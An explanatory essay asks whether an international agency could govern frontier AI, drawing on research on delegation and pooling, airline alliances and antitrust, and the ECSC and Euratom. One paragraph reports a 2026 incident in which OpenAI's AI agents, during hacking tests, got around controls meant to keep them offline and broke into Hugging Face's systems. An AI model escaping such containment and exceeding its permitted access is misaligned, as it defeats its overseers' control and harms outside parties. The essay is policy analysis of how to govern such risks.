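# Could an international agency govern advanced AI as existing supranational bodies govern other fields?

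## What does pooling sovereignty mean, and what would an AI agency do?

An international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an organisation of states that sets rules for the most capable AI systems and checks that their developers follow them. No worldwide organisation has that power today, although the European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers that offer such systems in the EU market. Proposals for such an agency go back at least to 2013, and they multiplied in 2023, when AI companies, academics and a group of former world leaders put forward versions. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of several countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states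 to agree on a multilateral framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

Most proposals for an AI agency borrow from an existing organisation, such as the agencies that deal with air travel or nuclear material. Whether this makes sense depends on what those organisations can make their members do, and political scientists have fairly precise terms for this.

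### Sovereignty, pooling and delegation

Sovereignty is a state's legal right to decide matters on its territory without another authority's consent. For example, a parliament can lower the speed limit on its motorways without a neighbouring government's approval. States can give up part of this right by pooling or delegating it.

Pooling sovereignty means that states decide jointly, under a rule that lets the others outvote any one of them, and a state that loses the vote must still accept the result. For example, in the Universal Postal Union, the body through which countries agree to deliver each other's letters, member states settle the budget and ordinary policy by simple majority and amend the constitution by a two-thirds majority.

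Delegation means that states hand a task or decision to a body that then acts without asking them each time. Flat owners do the same when they hire a building manager who can call a plumber or chase a late payer without convening a meeting. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, has a secretariat that drafts most of the bloc's laws and can take a member government to the bloc's court.

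A state that delegates risks empowering a body that pursues its own agenda, while a state that pools risks being outvoted on something it cares about. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, take this point from the political scientist David Lake, who thought that much of the worry about international organisations is really about pooling and that popular debate often misses the difference.

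A supranational body's decisions bind all its member states, including those that voted against them. The European Union is the usual example. When its ministers adopt a rule on product labels by qualified majority (a majority that counts both states and populations), the rule applies even in countries whose ministers voted no. In an intergovernmental body, a decision binds a state only if that state has accepted it. For example, members of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) decide everything by consensus, and its conventions bind only those that later ratify them.

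Many organisations fall somewhere in between. States can refuse a new rule from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety rules for shipping, but since 1972 the IMO has routinely presumed that they accept it unless they object within a set time.

### How much authority do states hand over?

Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organisations, as they stood in 2010, to find out which get more of each kind of authority. They based the scores on formal rules in treaties, statutes and rules of procedure, and left out practices with no written basis.

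To measure delegation, they asked whether an organisation's secretariat (its permanent staff) can take the initiative in nine areas, including drafting the budget, proposing policy, acting against members that have not paid and proposing changes to the founding treaty. They added the nine results and rescaled the total to a range of 0 to 1.

The pooling score covers the member states' own final decisions on policy, the budget, non-payment, admission of members, suspension of members and constitutional change. In each of these six areas, the score depends on whether a majority is enough, whether the decision is binding, and whether members must still ratify it. Unanimity scores zero, and a majority vote on a binding decision that needs no ratification scores the maximum. The weakest of the three elements determines the area's score, so a majority vote scores low if every state can later decline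 to ratify the decision. The total again ranges from 0 to 1.

The two scores are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). The European Union has the most delegation, while the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have the most pooling. The IMO is in the top tenth for pooling, yet its staff do little beyond secretarial support. The Andean Community is in the top quarter for delegation and the bottom quarter for pooling, because its members kept their vetoes. SAARC scores zero on both. How much power states should delegate to an AI agency and how much they should pool in it are therefore largely separate questions.

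The main finding is that organisations with more members tend to delegate and pool more authority, while those with a broader range of policies delegate more but pool less. In an organisation with a single policy, members typically decide without unanimity in three or four of their six areas, and the secretariat can set the agenda in one or two of its nine. In an organisation with 20 policies, the secretariat can set the agenda in four or five areas, but members decide without unanimity in only one of their six.

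Hooghe and Marks explain the pattern by what governments fear. When an organization has many members, national vetoes are likely to cause deadlock, so states have reason to give them up. When its remit is broad, governments can't foresee which decisions will hurt them at home, so they keep their vetoes and rely on a capable secretariat to manage the complexity.

On this pattern, an AI agency with global membership and one narrow job would be a fair candidate for majority voting, while one with authority over everything AI affects would be a poor candidate. This extrapolates from correlations across existing organisations. Large organisations also tend to be narrow, which makes the effects of size and scope harder to separate, although the result survived Hooghe and Marks's checks for this. Their model accounts for about 65% of the variation in pooling but only 24% of the variation in delegation.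 *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) presents a later version of the measure, with yearly scores for 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010.

Some of the smaller findings are less encouraging for an AI agency. Organisations delegate less when one member is much more powerful than the rest, at least when power is measured by military and industrial weight. None of the 72 secretariats takes the final decision on policy, budgets or appointments, so an agency whose staff alone could write binding rules for AI would go beyond anything in the sample. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which pool sovereignty the most, make loan decisions that mainly affect the borrowing countries, not the countries whose weighted votes carry the decision. An AI agency with one vote per state would reverse this, because most of the voters would have no frontier developers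 and the rules would fall on the few countries that do.

### Why one country's rules may not be enough

Frontier AI, also called advanced AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that models on the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

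Compute is the processing that developers use to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. It interests would-be regulators because it relies on physical hardware. A small number of countries dominate the chip supply chain, and a large training run needs a large data centre, which is easier to spot than software. But compute becomes less useful for regulation over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs $100 million of compute today would need $1 million of compute in four years, and many more people could afford to train one.

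One reason not to leave the governance of advanced AI to national law is that harm crosses borders. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes a simple case in which someone in one country misuses a system from a second country to do damage in a third. The third country's rules reach neither the developer nor the culprit. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that no one can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) have left the developer's control. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it.

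The other reason is competition. A state that restrains its own developers bears the full burden of doing so, while every state benefits from the added safety, and it may fall behind a rival that does not do the same. Opponents of AI regulation were already using this argument in 2023, and Ho and colleagues expected it to grow stronger as the technology improved.

These reasons call for different agencies. Common standards and technical help would help a lot if some governments don't know how to regulate AI or haven't got round to it. But if each government fears the others will cheat, standards do very little without verification, which means checks by others that a party does what it promised.

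In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot", acknowledged that agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed, and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. According to Biometric Update, the UN's scientific panel on AI counted the incident among the clearest signs so far of how people might lose control of AI systems. It is limited evidence for an international agency, because both companies are American and American law could in principle have dealt with the whole affair. But an agent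 can reach systems abroad over a network as easily as those nearby, and outsiders depended on OpenAI for the facts. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research did an independent analysis, but OpenAI commissioned it and confined it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

States may not need a new organisation to govern AI. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes several alternatives. A country or bloc with a large market can regulate on its own and count on foreign companies to adapt. Lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, or existing organisations can extend their mandates to cover it. Maas and Villalobos chose to study new institutions, but they warned that the trend in world politics is towards extending existing ones, and that proposals which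 copy organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed.

### What an agency could do

An international AI agency could assess the science, so that governments argue from the same facts, and write standards for how developers build, test and release models. It could carry out inspections and enforce the standards by attaching consequences to what inspectors find. It could also develop AI as a joint project of its members, or share the benefits with countries that have no frontier developers. Ho and colleagues, eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, divide the work more finely into eight functions, with separate entries for safety research, help with implementing standards and control over inputs such as chips, but none for penalties.

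They then group the functions into four imaginary institutions, which became a starting point for the present debate.

The Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate, gathering experts to report the evidence without telling governments how to act on it. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues use for comparison had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, but when they wrote, there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI for a commission to assess. Critics cited by Maas and Villalobos add that the IPCC followed two decades of international assessments, and that researchers who study digital technologies often lack access to the data. Ho and colleagues thought a commission worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a politically representative one could reach consensus.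 The UN has nonetheless set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which issued its second thematic brief in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

The Advanced AI Governance Organization is the closest of the four to what most people mean by an AI agency. It would set standards, help governments put them into practice and possibly monitor compliance. Agreement gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, reviews whether countries have adopted the right regulations. The most intrusive monitoring would send inspectors to look for large data centres and enter them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites.

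Ho and colleagues see other problems for this organisation. AI develops faster than international bodies set standards. Billions of people already use AI, so someone has to distinguish the dangerous systems from the rest and keep updating that distinction. Above all, states have to want to join. FATF's example is slightly encouraging, since many countries outside it follow its standards because they think it is in their interest.

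The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy, commission or build advanced systems and widen access to them, much as Gavi, a public-private partnership, supplies vaccines to poor countries. Access could also serve as a reward for states that accept the rules. But the capabilities that make general-purpose systems worth sharing may also make them open to misuse. In its November brief, the UN panel also advised countries that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity, and that they can adapt openly available models or build narrow ones. If the panel is right, the promise of frontier access would encourage less cooperation than the designers hoped.

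The AI Safety Project would copy the European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN), the shared physics laboratory near Geneva, by giving leading researchers the compute and model access to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Ho and colleagues, who propose the project, warn that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where the risky work happens. Those companies might also refuse access to their models because visiting researchers could copy them.

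Maas and Villalobos cast a wider net. They reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

The classification covers things that the four institutions leave out or do not clearly distinguish. It includes political forums such as the G7 and G20, as well as emergency response, for which the review found few proposals. It also separates enforcement, which includes bans, licences and export controls, from coordination. Proposals for enforcement were especially common, and many amounted to some kind of "IAEA for AI".

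Later writers have mostly worked within these categories. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still uses the seven models, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still draws on the examples of the IAEA, the IPCC, the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. Microsoft had asked which institution AI governance should imitate. After a workshop with specialists on six such institutions, it decided that the more important question was which governance functions AI needs, because each institution had something to offer for at least one of them.

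There is a fair amount of agreement on which existing bodies could be models for each function. Siegele's *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* narrows the favourites to three: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for setting standards, CERN for research and the IAEA as the "nuclear cop". The list below adds the IPCC and the health partnerships.

| Function | Usual model |
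|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | IPCC |
| Standards | ICAO, with FATF as a less formal alternative |
| Inspection | IAEA |
| Enforcement | IAEA, together with the treaties behind it |
| Joint development | CERN |
| Sharing of benefits | Gavi and the Global Fund; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank where the goods are dangerous |

The enforcement row is the weakest. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), nuclear models are prominent in proposals for safety standards, monitoring and verification, but the idea of an "IAEA for AI" also faces heavy criticism. Maas and Villalobos note that the strength of an agency like the IAEA depends on supporting treaties and on specific incentives for states to take part. Without those, a copy of the agency could find violations but do little about them.

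## How do airline alliances bind rivals that stay independent?

An airline alliance is an agreement among airlines that remain separate companies but sell seats on each other's planes and honour each other's frequent-flyer points. The closest partners also set fares and schedules together. No treaty requires airlines to join, and members often compete, so alliances give some idea of how far rivals will choose to tie themselves together.

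### Why airlines ally instead of merging

In most industries, a company can try to win a foreign rival's customers by buying the rival, but aviation law makes this very hard. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the basis of international air law, each state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so a foreign airline needs that state's permission to fly in. States mostly exchange these permissions through two-country agreements, and they usually reserve them for airlines that the other country's citizens own and control. If Japanese investors bought a Kenyan airline, for example, India might stop it from flying between Kenya and India on the ground that India had granted the route to a Kenyan-owned airline.

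National law adds a second barrier. In the United States, foreigners may hold at most 25% of an airline's voting shares, and American citizens must actually control the company. Havel and Sanchez observed in *Restoring Global Aviation's "Cosmopolitan Mentalité"* (2011) that there are American, British and Canadian airlines but no truly transnational one. The EU removed this barrier between its members, and airlines there have combined. Air France and KLM, for example, have belonged to one holding company since 2004. This suggests that alliances are at least partly a substitute for mergers that the law forbids.

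### From shared tickets to shared revenue

The loosest form of cooperation is the interline agreement, in which two airlines accept each other's passengers on a single ticket and transfer their bags, but otherwise operate independently. In a code-share, an airline sells seats on a partner's flight under its own flight number.

Airlines go further when they join a global alliance such as Star Alliance (founded in 1997), oneworld (1999) or SkyTeam (2000). Members share lounges, recognise each other's frequent flyers and meet common service standards. But two members can still fly the same route and undercut each other's fares.

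In a joint venture, airlines coordinate schedules, prices and capacity in a particular market, such as flights between the United States and Mexico, and share the revenue. The industry calls the closest ventures "metal-neutral", because neither partner cares whose plane the passenger boards. The venture between Delta and Aeromexico is fairly typical. The Points Guy's *Court overturns DOT termination of Delta-Aeromexico pact* puts the venture's share of seats between the United States and Mexico at just under 20%, slightly behind American Airlines, and credits the partners with dozens of new routes in a decade. The two companies run the rest of their networks independently.

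### What joint pricing does to fares

A small example shows why partners want to set prices together. Suppose a trip has two legs, each flown by a different airline. The number of passengers is 120 minus the total fare, and carrying them costs nothing.

If the airlines set their prices separately, each picks the price that earns it the most given what the other charges. When the other airline charges *p*, that price is half of (120 − *p*). Both prices fit this rule only when each airline charges 40. The trip then costs 80, so 40 people fly, and each airline earns 40 × 40 = 1,600, for a total of 3,200.

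If the airlines instead set one price for the whole trip, they earn the most by charging 60. At that price, 60 people fly and the airlines earn 3,600. Passengers pay a quarter less and the airlines make more money. An airline that raises its fare drives away passengers whom its partner would also have carried. When it sets its price alone, it ignores its partner's loss, so it charges more than is best even for the two airlines together.

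An agreement to charge 60 wouldn't hold by itself, however, because either airline could earn more by breaking it. Suppose the partners charge 30 each and one secretly raises the price of its leg to 45. The trip now costs 75, so only 45 people fly. The airline that broke the deal earns 2,025 instead of 1,800, while its partner's income drops to 1,350. If the airlines split all revenue equally, the same move cuts the cheating airline's income from 1,800 to about 1,690, so it has no reason to cheat. Revenue sharing is probably the most binding part of an alliance. It needs no separate penalty, although each partner must be able to check the other's books.

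Joint pricing instead raises fares where the partners used to compete. Suppose demand is the same, but for a single nonstop route that both airlines fly, and each airline chooses how many seats to offer. If they act separately, each offers 40 seats and the fare settles at 40. If they act together, they offer 60 seats in total and charge 60. Their combined profit rises from 3,200 to 3,600, as before, but passengers pay 50% more. A regulator therefore can't infer from two airlines' eagerness to cooperate whether their customers will gain.

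The evidence on connecting trips fits the first case well. Brueckner and Whalen (2000), in *The Price Effects of International Airline Alliances*, found that alliance partners charged about 25% less for such trips than airlines with no alliance between them. (The example also gives 25%, but only by coincidence.) On routes between the partners' hubs, where they had competed, the estimates implied fares about 5% higher, but the effect was not statistically significant.

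Later studies agree that some form of cooperation makes connecting trips cheaper, but disagree about how much is needed. Gillespie and Richard, economists at the US Justice Department, argued in 2012 that partners could achieve the lower connecting fares without permission to set prices jointly. They also argued that fares on nonstop transatlantic routes were higher where joint ventures had left fewer independent competitors. Calzaretta, Eilat and Israel (2017) found no significant increase on such routes. This dispute over the harm to nonstop passengers is one reason governments review joint ventures case by case.

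### Governments control the last step

Rivals that coordinate prices and capacity would normally break antitrust law. In the United States, the Department of Transportation can grant an international alliance antitrust immunity. Kallay (2025), a senior Justice Department official, explained in the speech *Clearing the Runway for Unfettered Competition in the Airline Industry* that the Department of Transportation must refuse an agreement that substantially reduces competition, unless the agreement meets a serious transport need or brings important public benefits that no reasonable, less anticompetitive alternative could provide.

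The US government has also used antitrust immunity to get open-skies agreements from other governments. These agreements let the airlines of both countries fly between them with almost no limits on routes or frequency. The Netherlands signed one in 1992, and a few months later KLM and the American carrier Northwest received immunity for their alliance. Since then, the Department of Transportation has generally expected open skies in return for immunity.

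American Airlines and JetBlue copied the revenue sharing and capacity coordination of international ventures when they formed the Northeast Alliance, but they could not apply for immunity because both were American. The Justice Department, six states and the District of Columbia sued in 2021. In 2023, a federal court in Massachusetts found that the alliance had effectively ended competition between the two airlines in the region and ordered them to dissolve it. Kallay concluded that granting immunity to some companies tempts others to imitate them without it.

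Regulators can also withdraw immunity. The Department of Transportation approved the Delta–Aeromexico venture in 2016 on several conditions, including that the partners give up some slots (take-off and landing times) at Mexico City's main airport. It withdrew the approval in September 2025. The airlines would have had to dissolve a partnership almost ten years old, as Sicurella reported in *Delta and Aeromexico's joint venture preserved after court order* (2026). The department objected mostly to the actions of the Mexican government, which had confiscated slots, banned cargo-only flights from the airport and kept a slot allocation system that favoured Aeromexico.

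An appeals court threw out the order on 20 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates DOT Order Withdrawing Delta-Aeromexico Antitrust Immunity*, the judges objected that the department had looked at one airport, although it had always studied the whole market before. They also noted that it had approved two Japanese ventures without open skies at Tokyo's Haneda airport, and had not adequately explained why Mexico City was different. The airlines spent almost a year unsure whether they could keep a contract that neither wanted to end, but they had a statute, a record of earlier decisions and a court to appeal to.

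### Getting in and getting out

An airline that sells a partner's flights under its own name has good reason to care whether the partner's planes are safe. Much of the checking is done through the Operational Safety Audit run by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. The audit examines how an airline manages its flights, maintenance, training and organization, and airlines normally have to renew it every two years. IATA requires it of its members, and the big alliances expect it of theirs.

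Audited airlines have fewer accidents. IATA's figures for 2019 show 0.92 accidents per million flights for airlines on its audit register and 1.63 for the others. It's hard to say how much of the difference the audit causes, because airlines that pass often come from countries with strict regulators and tend to have more money for new aircraft and training. IATA also runs the audit and reports the results itself. Still, rivals that depend on each other's reputations have agreed to let outsiders examine them, which many industries have not done.

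An airline can leave an alliance fairly easily. SAS, the Scandinavian airline, helped found Star Alliance but left at the end of August 2024 and joined SkyTeam the next day, after Air France-KLM had bought a stake in it. LATAM, the largest airline group in South America, left oneworld in 2020, after Delta had agreed to buy 20% of the group for $1.9 billion and contribute $350 million towards the cost of changing partners. In both cases, a member of a competing alliance had made the move worthwhile. Neither airline lost its licence or its right to fly. A joint venture is harder to leave because the partners have built their schedules around each other, but the loss from leaving is still commercial.

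### What carries over to AI developers

Airlines in an alliance give up their freedom to set their own prices and schedules on some routes. As companies, they have no sovereignty to give up, and their alliance can't change the law of the countries they fly to or bind airlines outside it. An alliance is therefore a poor model for the powers of an international AI agency, though it may be a good one for what AI developers could promise each other.

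Airline alliances differ greatly from a safety agreement among AI developers because public regulators already oversee aviation safety. If all three alliances dissolved, national regulators would still license pilots and inspect planes under standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Regulators can also override the partners. Delta had to suspend its code-share with Aeromexico from 2021 to 2023 because the US aviation regulator had downgraded Mexico's safety oversight. AI developers face much less public regulation, so if they agreed on safety limits among themselves and the agreement collapsed, fewer safeguards would remain.

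Easy exit also matters more for AI than for airlines. When SAS changed alliances, Star Alliance lost some connecting traffic. If AI developers agreed to hold back dangerous capabilities and one of them left, it could gain a lead and push the others to abandon their restraint too. Revenue sharing could in principle weaken the incentive to leave, as it does between airlines, but developers that split their income would be close to a merger, and regulators would treat them that way.

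The fare example also counts against the analogy. Airlines that fly successive legs of a trip sell complements, and passengers can gain when they cooperate. Leading AI developers mostly sell substitutes, like two airlines on the same nonstop route. If they agree to release less, they may make the world safer, but they may also make more money because customers have fewer good alternatives. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the developers' motive is safety or profit.

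AI developers could adopt the practice of making access to a partnership depend on an outside audit, for instance by sharing sensitive safety research only with companies that had passed one. Aviation also has a long history of exchanging information about hazards. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, cited the airline industry as a precedent when he disclosed in September 2026 that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The precedent is sound for safety information but much weaker for limits on what each company develops, since airlines that agree on capacity need antitrust immunity.

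### Would an agreed slowdown be legal?

This question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that leading developers slow down together so that safety work could catch up. The Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that he thought the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed common federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

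American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argued that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

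The antitrust risk depends on how developers design the pause. Felstead used the example of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and the others stop work on similar models. If each company decides independently whether to stop, the risk is low because there is no agreement to challenge under antitrust law. If they all sign a contract, the risk is high. In a middle version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a contract among all the companies, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

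Firm commitments, duties to notify each other, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause among developers credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market, but no company can count on that.

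Sharing information about threats carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports, but not necessarily for discussing capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

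Officials have mostly taken a similar line. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and he offered to meet any developer with a concern. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he warned that companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption may be trying to shut out challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. In the Delta–Aeromexico case, the US government likewise feared that a joint venture with antitrust immunity and a friendly regulator would keep other airlines out of Mexico City.

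The developers apparently found these assurances insufficient. Woodward said on 17 September that no company had yet approached his office. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

They are cautious partly because private parties can sue as well as the government. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and thereby reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Much of the alleged coordination consists of Amodei's essay and the other executives' public replies to it. These are allegations, and executives can agree publicly without having made a deal. But the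 suit shows that companies can be sued largely over public statements, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

Existing protections cover only part of what developers might want to do, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out about the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an American law that shelters some joint research. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and began consulting on new ones in early 2026. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, urged the agencies to presume that joint research is lawful when the partners hold no more than 25% of the market. The leading developers together would probably exceed that share on most definitions of the market.

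Antitrust specialists seem to favour guidance over an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, assembled a group of experts and asked them about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies can learn from guidance how the agencies intend to act, and a court may find it persuasive, but customers and state governments can still sue.

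Coordination among AI developers that restricts innovation could also breach the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. Huijts concluded in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that developers could probably hold carefully structured discussions of common safety standards, as long as these did not keep new companies out.

The simplest solution is for a government to impose the limit. Felstead notes that a company would plainly not be conspiring with its rivals if it obeyed a statute requiring developers to stop at a given capability threshold (a measured level of what a model can do). He saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one. The legal protection a statute would give is an argument for public rules over a private club of developers. If an international agency merely gave companies a place to agree on limits, they could face the same lawsuits. They would be much safer legally if the agency's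 member states wrote the limits into their own law.

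## How does the European Union bind states that chose to join?

Countries could promise each other to write the same limits on AI into national law, but each would have to trust the others to pass and enforce them. Members of the European Union rely much less on such trust. They follow even rules they voted against, their own judges apply those rules, and the EU's court can fine a government that disobeys. They all chose to join, although West Germany, one of the six founders, was still under Allied occupation when it signed the first treaty.

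### Coal and steel, but not armies

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed to place French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. Making weapons required both materials, so running the two industries together would make it hard for either country to arm against the other. War between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", according to the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the talks, and the six countries signed a treaty in April 1951.

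The member states delegated a great deal of power to the High Authority, whose nine members decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951, CVCE's English text) allowed it to tax coal and steel production at up to 1% of its average value, or more if two-thirds of the member governments agreed. The Authority could also demand information from companies, and its inspectors had the same powers in each country as that country's own tax officials.

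A company that withheld information or knowingly gave false information risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the violation continued. For example, a steelmaker with sales of 365 million francs a year could owe 3.65 million francs, plus another 50,000 a day. National authorities had to enforce the fine after checking only that the document imposing it was genuine. The company could appeal to the Community's court, and only that court could suspend payment.

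The High Authority had less power over governments. It could not fine a state that broke the treaty, but it could set a deadline for the state to comply, and the state could appeal to the court. After that, if two-thirds of the governments agreed, the High Authority could withhold money it owed the state or let the other members restrict trade with it.

Governments also kept control of some of the biggest decisions through a Council of ministers. An ordinary majority in the Council had to include at least one state that produced 20% or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. At the start only West Germany and France produced that much, so the four smaller members could not outvote both of them. An AI agency could copy this rule by requiring the consent of at least one country with frontier developers, which would partly answer the objection that most of the states voting would have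 nothing at stake.

When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the High Authority asked to declare a crisis and impose production quotas, but the Council refused. In 1980 the European Commission, which had inherited the High Authority's powers, declared a crisis in steel and set compulsory quotas for companies. The treaty gave officials real power over an industry, but they could use the strongest of those powers only when enough governments agreed.

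West Germany had good reason to accept the High Authority. The Allies already supervised the Ruhr, its main industrial region, and under the new treaty France would submit to the same rules. France gained a lasting say over German industry, which a temporary occupation could not provide. Each government gained some control over its neighbour's producers in exchange for giving up control over its own.

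An attempt to do the same with armies failed. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted West Germany to rearm, which alarmed France. The French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German troops. The same six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952, and four of them ratified it. Then, on 30 August 1954, the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to postpone debate on the treaty indefinitely, which ended the plan.

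*The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* (Deschamps, 1997) describes an unlikely alliance of Communists and supporters of General de Gaulle, who both saw the treaty as an unacceptable surrender of sovereignty. Many deputies still remembered the German occupation and opposed any German rearmament. Others disliked joining a military project without Britain, or resented American pressure to ratify. The veteran politician Édouard Herriot told the Assembly that the Defence Community "would mean the end of France", according to the newspaper report *Final Vote* (Papers Past).

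The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol adds that the danger seemed smaller by 1954, because Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended. The treaty had also become less attractive to France, because German negotiators had secured the removal of most of the terms in Pleven's first version that treated West Germany less favourably than the other states. French deputies may have been more willing to control the German army than to place their own under the same control.

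Mourlon-Druol gives some weight to the election of June 1951, which strengthened the plan's opponents. But the Assembly elected that June approved the Coal and Steel Community in December, by 377 votes to 233. Less than three years later, much the same deputies refused to put the army under the supranational control they had accepted for heavy industry. The vote against the plan was fairly close, and it might have gone the other way in 1952, so the case doesn't prove that states never pool armed forces. Still, EU members have not tried anything as ambitious since, and they take almost all defence decisions unanimously.

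West Germany rearmed despite the rejection of the Defence Community. In May 1955 it joined NATO, the American-led military alliance, and built a national army there, which gave it more independence than the Community would have. Governments that reject an AI agency as too intrusive may likewise end up with a looser arrangement that constrains their rivals less.

Much therefore depends on whether governments regard frontier AI as an industry or as part of their armed forces. Its chips and data centres somewhat resemble coal and steel in that they are bulky, relatively few companies control them, and they have both civilian and military uses. But a government that expects AI to decide wars will be about as reluctant to share control of it as French deputies were to share control of their army.

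### Inspectors with direct access to companies

Less than three years after the French vote, the six governments accepted close supervision of nuclear material. In 1957 they founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) to develop nuclear power, and they gave the Commission, its executive, the job of checking that companies use the material only as they have declared. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, writes in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that companies report their stocks directly to the Commission and that their governments have no right to intervene.

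The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sets out the inspection procedure. The Commission must consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in its territory, but not before later ones. Inspectors can at any time see the places and records that involve nuclear material and the people who deal with it. A government may send its own officials along, as long as they don't delay the visit. If someone refuses entry, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

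The Commission can also punish a company without going through its government. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. Mildenstein counts eight cases between 1990 and 2006. Seven ended in warnings, and in the other the Commission placed ANF, a German company, under administration. The number of cases alone doesn't show whether companies behaved well or the Commission was lenient.

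Euratom's reach has two limits. Its inspectors mostly compare a company's accounts with what is on site, and they do not routinely take the environmental samples that might reveal secret work. The treaty also exempts material once a state is processing it for defence. France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960 while it was a Euratom member. A similar exemption would be far more damaging for AI, because a government could run copies of one model in both hospitals and weapons programmes, whereas uranium in a warhead cannot also fuel a power station.

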